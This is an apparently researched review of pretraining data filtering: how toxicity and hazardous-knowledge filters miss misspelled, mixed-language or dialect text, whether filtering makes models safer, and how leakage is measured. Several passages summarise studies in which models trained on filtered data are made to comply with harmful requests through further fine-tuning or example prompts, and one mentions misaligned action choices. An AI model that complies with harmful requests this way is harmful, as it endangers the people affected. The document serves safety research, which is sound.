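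In a study by Stranisci and colleagues, two students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that toxicity filters had flagged. One described how doctors examine warts, and a classifier had flagged it, perhaps because it mentions scraping skin and blood clots. The filters' precision on web text can't be taken as 11.5%, because the sample included extra cases on which the filters disagreed, and because the students weighed the harm of keeping each text against the harm of losing it, rather than judging only whether it was toxic. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of their decisions. There is no agreed standard for what a toxicity filter should remove, so any figure for its recall or precision depends partly on who labelled the test data.

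### Misspelled and mixed-language abuse

Tests of altered abusive text mostly use short messages, but they consistently show that altering toxic text makes it harder to classify. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) compares how 12 language models judge Chinese text before and after its characters are altered. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points on average, and no single model accounted for the drop. The models missed more hateful text and flagged more harmless text.

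Text that mixes languages causes similar trouble. Chebolu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection*, studied Indian messages that switch languages, often with Indian words spelled in Latin letters. English toxicity tools gave useful scores for some messages and misleading scores for others. The researchers trained a system to learn how far to trust each score in a given context. It beat ordinary classifiers in 10 of 12 tests on familiar data and 7 of 8 on data from a different collection. The largest gains were on the most serious abuse, such as explicit slurs and violent threats.

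Near the removal threshold, a small drop in a classifier's score can change whether a filter removes a text. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) makes this point by comparing moderation decisions, as well as accuracy, on clean and code-mixed versions of the same content. If a message scores 0.52 in plain English and 0.48 in mixed English and Hindi, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes only the plain English version.

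Training classifiers on altered text helps, and the examples may not need to cover every combination of alterations. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* compares classifiers trained on text with different levels of alteration. The classifier trained on all levels together performed best. Among those trained on a single level, the best was trained on the easiest examples, which had two kinds of alteration each, and it handled more heavily altered text comparatively well.

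### Catching variants without losing dialect

The word list used to filter C4 removed too much dialect and let variants of offensive words through. Native speakers judged 29% of the African American Language texts sampled from the filtered corpus inappropriate for a model to generate, though they often disagreed with one another. Many of these texts contained a swear word from the list, spelled differently or with asterisks in place of letters.

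A filter could catch more altered terms with a looser list, for example by matching any string within one letter of a listed term. It would also be more likely to flag dialect by mistake, because writers of dialect often spell words as they sound. Suppose each innocent non-standard spelling has a 0.1% chance of resembling a listed term. A 500-word page with five such spellings would have a 0.5% chance of being wrongly removed, while one with 100 would have a 9.5% chance, 19 times as high, even though the same rule applies to every word.

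These numbers are invented, and no one appears to have measured how dialect losses change as a developer loosens a word list. The risk probably extends to minority languages and creoles, whose ordinary words may look like misspelled English. For instance, the classifier that Deas and colleagues used labeled a passage of Hawaiian Creole as African American Language.

Adding specific variant spellings found in real abuse to the blocklist should remove less dialect text than approximate matching, but the list will always lag behind new spellings. A classifier trained on both altered abuse and harmless dialect could use the surrounding words to tell them apart. Its developer would still need to check false alarms separately for each dialect, because 500,000 wrongly removed documents would be a tiny share of a large corpus but could be most of its documents in one dialect.

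### Do cleaner data make safer models?

A developer might accept these losses if filtering reliably made models less toxic, but the evidence is mixed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that harmful pretraining data sometimes improves a system's safety and sometimes reduces it. Much of the argument rests on two 2025 studies.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used two classifiers to score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and kept the higher score, so either classifier could mark a page as unsafe. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of data. Every model later had the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and almost none then complied with such requests. Differences between the models appeared only after a little more training on harmless school maths, which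 weakened the refusals.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths training |
|---|---|
| All pages, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages, plus rewritten versions of pages that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus texts explaining why the harmful content is wrong | 20.0% |

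Filtering alone made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe content can't learn how to respond to it. But keeping only pages that scored 0 is much stricter than removing abuse. It also removes mildly sensitive pages, some of which probably discuss a harm responsibly. The gap of 5 percentage points between the two models could also be partly due to chance. The improvement from the added texts is larger, but those texts demonstrate the desired behaviour directly, so the improvement doesn't show that the original toxic pages would have helped.

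Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models of about a billion parameters on real toxic text. They used the same 20 billion tokens from C4 in every mixture and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its extreme content, which made up 0% to 25% of the data. They trained two models on each mixture and used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

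They then tried to reduce the toxicity in several ways. Steering finds directions in a model's internal state that correspond to toxicity and shifts that state away from them as the model writes. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and preference training teaches it to favour the better answer in a pair. The table gives results on two prompt sets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

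| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

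Training on 4chan posts made untreated models more toxic, but after every treatment the models trained on 10% 4chan were less toxic than those trained without it. Above 10%, the benefit of steering shrank. The models also became better at recognising toxic text as the share of 4chan rose.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to how a model stores ideas. A model has to represent more ideas than it has dimensions, so a rare idea shares space with others. In a toy model with four dimensions, a rare pattern overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the pattern became more common in the training data. If toxicity overlaps less with other ideas, a developer can suppress it with less damage to everything else.

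Their result on deliberate attacks is weaker. With no steering, attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both kinds of model. With strong steering, the rate was 46% for the model trained without 4chan data and 38.5% for the model trained with it, a difference of 15 prompts out of 200 that could easily be chance. The "clean" data also included some toxic text, since Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1% of C4 pages are toxic. The experiment therefore compares training on a little toxic text with training on a lot of it, and can't show what perfect filtering would do.

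### Knowledge and tendencies

These results seem to conflict with Deep Ignorance, where filtering out biology text gave lasting protection. O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by hypothesizing that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on tendencies, such as being abusive or agreeing to harmful requests. A model can produce an insult from ordinary words and grammar, which no filter removes, and it needs even less to agree to a request. They suggest that exposure to bad examples helps only with tendencies.

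To test their hypothesis, O'Brien and colleagues took two models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and tried to make them comply with 250 harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt through further training, and much easier to corrupt with a prompt containing examples of compliance. Circuit breaking protected both models well. O'Brien and colleagues see these results as support for their hypothesis, but caution that the models were small.

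The result with example prompts doesn't separate knowledge from tendencies very well, because the models with filtered biology data also lost their protection when a prompt supplied what the filter had removed.

The difference between the two kinds of filtering is clearer after further training. The models whose biology data was filtered still knew less than the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of training on biology papers, while filtering out toxic and harmful text gave little protection against about 1,200 steps of training on harmful answers. This fits the hypothesis, because a few thousand examples can teach a model to comply with almost any request but can't teach it facts they don't contain. However, the two experiments also differed in model size, filter and test. It would be more convincing to filter both kinds of text from one corpus, train a single model on the rest, and compare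 how quickly it learns each.

Other results suggest that filtering can change tendencies to some degree, contrary to the strongest version of the hypothesis. Li and colleagues' untreated models were less toxic when they were trained on a smaller amount of toxic text. In Alignment Pretraining, removing discussion of AI made a model less likely to choose misaligned actions, which is a tendency rather than a fact. An image generator trained without unsafe pictures also produced fewer of them, though it still produced some. These results better fit a narrower hypothesis, that filtering can weaken a bad tendency by default but doesn't stop a user from bringing it back.

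Abusive text can teach a model facts as well as tendencies. To recognise a new slur or coded insult, a model has to know what it means, and that meaning may appear only in abusive text. This could explain why Li and colleagues' models recognised toxicity better after training on 4chan. A strict filter might therefore remove knowledge that a model needs to avoid giving offence or to moderate a forum, while leaving it still able to produce rude text.

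### What leaked toxic text is likely to do

If this is right, toxic text that gets past a filter is usually less serious than leaked technical knowledge. One clear document may contain a dangerous fact that the model could not have learned elsewhere, but one more abusive forum post adds little to a tendency toward toxicity that the model can form from ordinary language. Li and colleagues also showed that post-training can reduce toxicity in a model trained on far more toxic text than a working filter would miss.

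For this reason, developers don't normally rely on filtering alone. The team behind Beam, for example, trained a second model on safety data and combined what it learned with the abilities of their main model. Text that gets past the filter matters more when people use a model without such training, or when they download a model's weights and undo the training. Li and colleagues increased the 4chan share in steps of 5%, so their results can't show whether the first 1% has an especially large effect, as it did in the experiments with Spanish stories and unsafe images.

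A filter that removes plainly spelled abuse leaves a corpus in which a larger share of the remaining abuse is misspelled, coded or in mixed languages. A model trained on that corpus might reproduce abuse in those forms, which are also harder for a classifier to catch in the model's output. No one seems to have tested this, but the possibility is a reason to look at what kind of toxic text remains as well as how much.

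Removing too much text may be reasonable if it gives high recall on technical knowledge. This is harder to defend for toxic text, because the last few percent that a filter misses probably matter less to the finished model, and a broader word list is likely to remove more writing by people who are already poorly represented in the data.

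## How leakage is measured

A developer who gives up harmless text to get high recall needs to know whether recall is high. The developer can count target documents in the corpus before training, and after training can test what the model learned. Either method can miss altered text, often for the same reason the filter did.

### Recall on labelled documents

The usual check is to run the filter on labelled documents and measure its recall, the share of target documents it catches. A good overall score doesn't guarantee high recall. In *DETER*, the classifier threshold with the best F1 score would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus.

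Deep Ignorance reports the best-documented figure for a word list, 98% recall. The test included 10,809 target documents, none of which had been used to build the list.

| Target documents in the test | Number | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and rewrites of them | 9,782 | about 9,588 | 98.02% |
| Web documents | 1,027 | 1,027 | 100% |
| All | 10,809 | about 10,615 | 98.21% |

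The web documents in the test, both harmful and harmless, came from a group of about 75,000 that the list had already flagged, so the test included almost no web documents that the list could have missed. The published precision figures imply that the list flagged practically all of the 6,637 harmless ones.

The estimate is fair for scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues tuned the list on a separate set of documents, and it then caught 98% of new ones from the same source. But the 9,782 test documents came from only 2,444 papers, because the test included three rewritten versions of each paper. The rewrites probably kept most of the specialist terms. A full paper also has many more chances than a short forum post to contain two listed terms.

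O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the list probably catches the vast majority of target documents. The test supports this for papers, but it is weak evidence about web pages and no evidence about altered text. A language model judged 11.4% of the 75,000 flagged web documents to be target content. If that share holds for all 34.5 million flagged documents, the list caught about 3.9 million target documents. If another million passed because they contained fewer than two listed terms, recall on the web would be about 80%, but the test would still have given 98.21%.

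### Sampling what passed

About 375 million documents passed the list unflagged. A developer can estimate how many of them are target content by reading a random sample.

Lawyers have the same problem when they search a company's files for evidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) uses the term "elusion" for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Samples of 2,399 documents became customary because they estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that a sample of about this size gives only a coarse estimate of recall. The estimate may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. The margin is much too wide for a web corpus. Two percent of 375 million documents is 7.5 million, nearly twice the number of target documents that the list seems to have caught.

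A sample can contain no target documents even when the corpus contains many. If a share p of the unflagged documents are target content, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a sample with no target documents gives 95% confidence that the true share is at most about 3/n. The table applies this rule to the 375 million documents. The last column assumes that the list flagged 3.9 million target documents.

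| Documents read, none of them target content | Most target documents that could remain | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.13 million | 78% |
| 10,000 | 113,000 | 97.2% |
| 100,000 | 11,300 | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,130 | 99.97% |

A clean sample of 10,000 documents would suggest that recall is high, but the filtered data could still contain 113,000 missed documents. If those all covered a few subjects, a model could learn a good deal from them.

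A developer would probably use a language model to read the larger samples. If the model wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000, a person can easily check the ten or so false alarms in a sample of 10,000. Target documents that the model misses are a bigger problem, because nobody sees them. If it catches only 70% of target documents, the limit of 113,000 rises to 161,000. It may well do worse on altered text, which is what the developer most wants to find. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a collection with "0%" unsafe images may still contain some that the labeller used to build it missed.

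A developer can find more of the missed documents by sampling heavily where they are likely to be, such as among documents with exactly one listed term or those closest in meaning to known target content. Suppose a classifier ranks the unflagged documents and the developer reads 5,000 from the top 1%. If 50 are target content, that 1% contains about 37,500 missed documents. A random sample of 10,000 from the whole corpus would include only one of them on average. But if the developer reads another 5,000 from the remaining 99% and finds no target content, that part could still hold 223,000 missed documents. These may well include altered documents, since a classifier that doesn't recognize them will rank them low.

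A count of documents also doesn't show how many facts leaked. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) searched Common Crawl for keywords from test questions, then had a language model check whether each matching document supported the answer. Only about 7% of the matches did so for astronomy, 10% for college biology and 22% for world religions. Most of the others were on a related subject or an unrelated one.

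### Planting altered documents

A random sample may contain no examples of a rare alteration, so a developer can instead alter copies of known target documents, put them through the filter and count how many pass. With 1,000 copies for each type of alteration, the margin of error on recall is at most about 3 percentage points. If the copies go in as raw web pages, the test also covers text extraction and normalisation. The developer can tag the copies and, before training, delete any that pass.

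NVIDIA tested its search for leaked benchmark questions in much the same way. A developer testing a keyword filter would also need to know how common each alteration is, as in this invented example.

| Form of the text | Share of target documents | Recall on planted copies | Missed per million target documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 95% | 98% | 19,000 |
| Another language | 3% | 20% | 24,000 |
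| Misspelled | 2% | 85% | 3,000 |

The filter's overall recall is 95.4%, and more than half of the documents it misses are in another language. The recall figures come from planted copies, but the share of documents with each type of alteration has to be estimated by sampling the corpus. Neither the recall figures nor the shares cover alterations that the developer hasn't thought of.

Planted documents can also show whether a model learns from the text that gets through, if they contain invented facts. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) includes instructions for having a language model turn a short Wikipedia passage into a long, plausible description of people, countries and events that don't exist. If the trained model can reproduce one of these facts, it must have learned it from a planted document. To test a particular filter, the documents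 would also need to contain some of its listed terms. This needn't make them dangerous, since the Deep Ignorance list includes words as ordinary as "bioinformatics".

### Loss on target text

Loss, or prediction error, is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct token, averaged over a text. It can reveal small differences between models that are too weak to answer test questions. *Beyond Data Filtering* relied on loss because its models, with at most 254 million parameters, were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results.

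Average loss can hide how much a model has learned about specific facts. Suppose that one token in 200 states such a fact, and that leaked documents raise the model's probability for those tokens from 0.03% to 14%. The model's average loss falls by only about 0.03, and a difference in writing style between two collections could easily have a larger effect. With planted facts, a researcher can avoid this problem by measuring loss only on the tokens that state them.

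Loss can also understate what a model knows. When researchers delete part of a network, the remaining model may give extremely low probabilities to words from the removed subject, which makes its loss very high. *Beyond Data Filtering* corrected for this by training a small adjustment to the model's output before measuring loss. It also checked individual tokens and found that loss had risen across the biology text, not just on a few words.

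### Knowledge tests

Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, and large models can score higher without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested three models this way, and they scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%), whereas three models guessing at random would all be right on about 20 questions. One of the models, Llama 3.3, had a training cutoff before WMDP was public, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions.

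The "robust" version, which drops those 405 questions, still contains clues. Based on the published scores, the three models would have got 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% on the remaining questions without being given the questions themselves. The filtered models in Deep Ignorance, which were given the questions, scored 34% to 37%, little better than the best of these three, though they were much smaller and may have been worse at using clues.

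The shorter test also loses some information. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the dropped questions, while the model trained on data filtered by the word list alone scored 49%. Since filtering lowered the score this much, those questions must have measured some knowledge too.

The "cloze" version hides most of these clues, because the model never sees the options together and the scoring adjusts for their length. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make sense only alongside the options, such as those answered "Both A and C". The main weakness of the remaining 1,076 questions is their difficulty. The unfiltered model scored only 11.3 points above chance, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. A model could therefore regain nearly a quarter of the measurable knowledge without scoring clearly above chance.

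Filtered models might also do badly because the filter removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 such questions from another test, after removing any that matched the word list. Both improved by about 2 points on the robust version, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap between them.

The test and the word list share a source, and changing the test's format doesn't fix this problem. O'Brien and colleagues built the list from papers in a collection of target papers that includes the ones WMDP's writers used for their questions. The list is therefore especially likely to catch text that the questions cover, and the scores are a weaker measure of whether a model knows dangerous facts from elsewhere. The questions are also written in English with standard spelling, so they could miss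 anything a model knows only in another language or under a misspelled name.

### Relearning cost

Relearning cost is the amount of further training on target content that a filtered model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. Measuring it can reveal knowledge that a model still has but no longer shows in its answers. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, an unlearning method removed biology knowledge from a finished model, but 50 steps of further training, with 13 million tokens of biology, restored it. The model trained with the weak filter needed 325 steps, and the one trained with the strict filter needed 350.

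Those last two figures suggest that the measure isn't very sensitive to leakage. The strict filter removed three more subjects that overlap with biology, but it increased the further training needed for relearning by only 8%. The amount needed also depends on the text and settings used for that training, and even on the scale of the model's weights. Reporting the whole course of relearning is more informative than reporting one final number. For example, the model trained with gradient masking stayed ahead of the strictly filtered one for the first 150 steps, but both reached the unfiltered model's level at step 350.

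A variation on this test, which no one seems to have tried, might suit altered text. Suppose a model has learned about a mushroom only under the misspelling "chantrelle". A little training on text that pairs this spelling with "chanterelle" but gives no facts about the mushroom might let the model answer questions that use the correct spelling. A model that had never learned the facts wouldn't improve.

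### A direct experiment

These measures can't show how much a model learned from altered text in particular, because real leakage also includes plain documents that the filter missed. An experiment on a harmless topic could separate the two:

1. Invent several hundred mushrooms and write many short documents about each one in plain English.
2. Make altered versions of the documents, such as misspelled, oddly spaced, translated, mixed-language and plainly described ones, and keep those that a word list misses.
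3. Train matched models on the same background text, for the same number of tokens. One gets no mushroom documents and another gets all the plain ones. The rest get only altered documents, at doses of perhaps 10, 100 and 1,000 per mushroom.
4. Train further models on the same doses of plain documents.
5. Ask every model about the mushrooms in plain English, using both multiple-choice questions and questions that need a written answer. Then repeat the questions with the altered names.

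The plain doses make the results easier to interpret. If a model learns as much from 1,000 misspelled documents as from 400 plain ones, each misspelled document counts as 0.4 of a plain one. A developer could multiply 0.4 by the estimated number of misspelled documents that passed the filter to get the equivalent number of plain documents.

With five alterations and three doses, the design needs 20 models. One model in Deep Ignorance took about 15,600 GPU-hours to train, so 20 of that size would take more than 300,000. Giving different mushrooms different doses within one model would take much less compute. However, the plain documents about some mushrooms would then expose the model to vocabulary that a real filter would have removed, which could make the altered documents easier to learn from. At least one model should therefore be trained on only altered mushroom documents.

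### Parts that researchers have already run

Several teams have compared models trained with a topic removed to models trained with it left in. Tice and colleagues kept the two corpora the same size by replacing each flagged document with a repeated one from the rest of the corpus. *Beyond Data Filtering* varied the amount of missed text, using Spanish stories, but the missed text was ordinary, unaltered Spanish and the researchers measured only loss.

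The closest experiment is in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. The researchers invented 2,048 facts, such as that "Arqous" is a spice made from celery stalks, and wrote 200 to 300 short documents about each one in each language. They divided the facts into 16 groups and gave each group a different combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in English and the same choices in Arabic. One group therefore had 1,000 Arabic exposures and no English ones, much like a subject that an English word list had removed only in English. They then fitted the equation

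accuracy in English = α + β₁ × English exposures + β₂ × Arabic exposures.

The ratio β₂/β₁ gives the value of an Arabic exposure relative to an English one. The researchers calculated the corresponding ratio for questions in Arabic and averaged the two. An exposure in the other language was worth 0.9% of one in the language of the question in a model with 360 million parameters, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 5.9% in a model with 7 billion. At those rates, 1,000 Arabic documents would teach the smaller model about as much as 9 English ones, and the larger model about as much as 59.

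The exact values are uncertain. Accuracy levels off as exposures increase, so a straight line fits it poorly. A curve fits better and gives a value below 0.2% for both models, but the researchers trust it less because its parameters can compensate for one another. They also trained only one model for each condition.

Arabic may be an unusually hard case. The team wrote the invented names in Arabic letters, so the model had to recognise them in another alphabet. Common human names gave a similar result, at 1.3%. In the experiments with translated test questions, Spanish carried over to English far better than Japanese, so these figures probably underestimate what a model would learn from a leaked Spanish document.

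Other versions of the experiment suggest that shared words matter more than shared letters. Writing the Arabic text in Latin letters left the value at about zero. Replacing each Arabic word with an English one, while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar, raised it to 12.6% in the smaller model. A misspelled English document keeps most of its words and all of its grammar, so its content may transfer even better, but the researchers didn't test one. Mixing Arabic and English words in up to 60% of documents made no clear difference, but they left the invented facts out of the mixing, so the result doesn't show what a model learns from a fact in a mixed-language document.

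Mohri and colleagues trained models on 670 million tokens from Common Crawl plus varying amounts of other web documents with their words in random order, up to eight times as much as the original text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, got worse at predicting ordinary text whatever amount was added. With enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with the shuffled documents than without them at every amount except the largest, where it was still improving when training stopped. Pilot runs with small models may therefore understate how much larger models learn from damaged text.

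Shuffling leaves every keyword intact, so a word list would still catch the shuffled documents. The test also measured general prediction, not knowledge of a topic. No one appears to have published an experiment in which a model learns facts only from misspelled or mixed-language documents and then answers questions about those facts in plain language.
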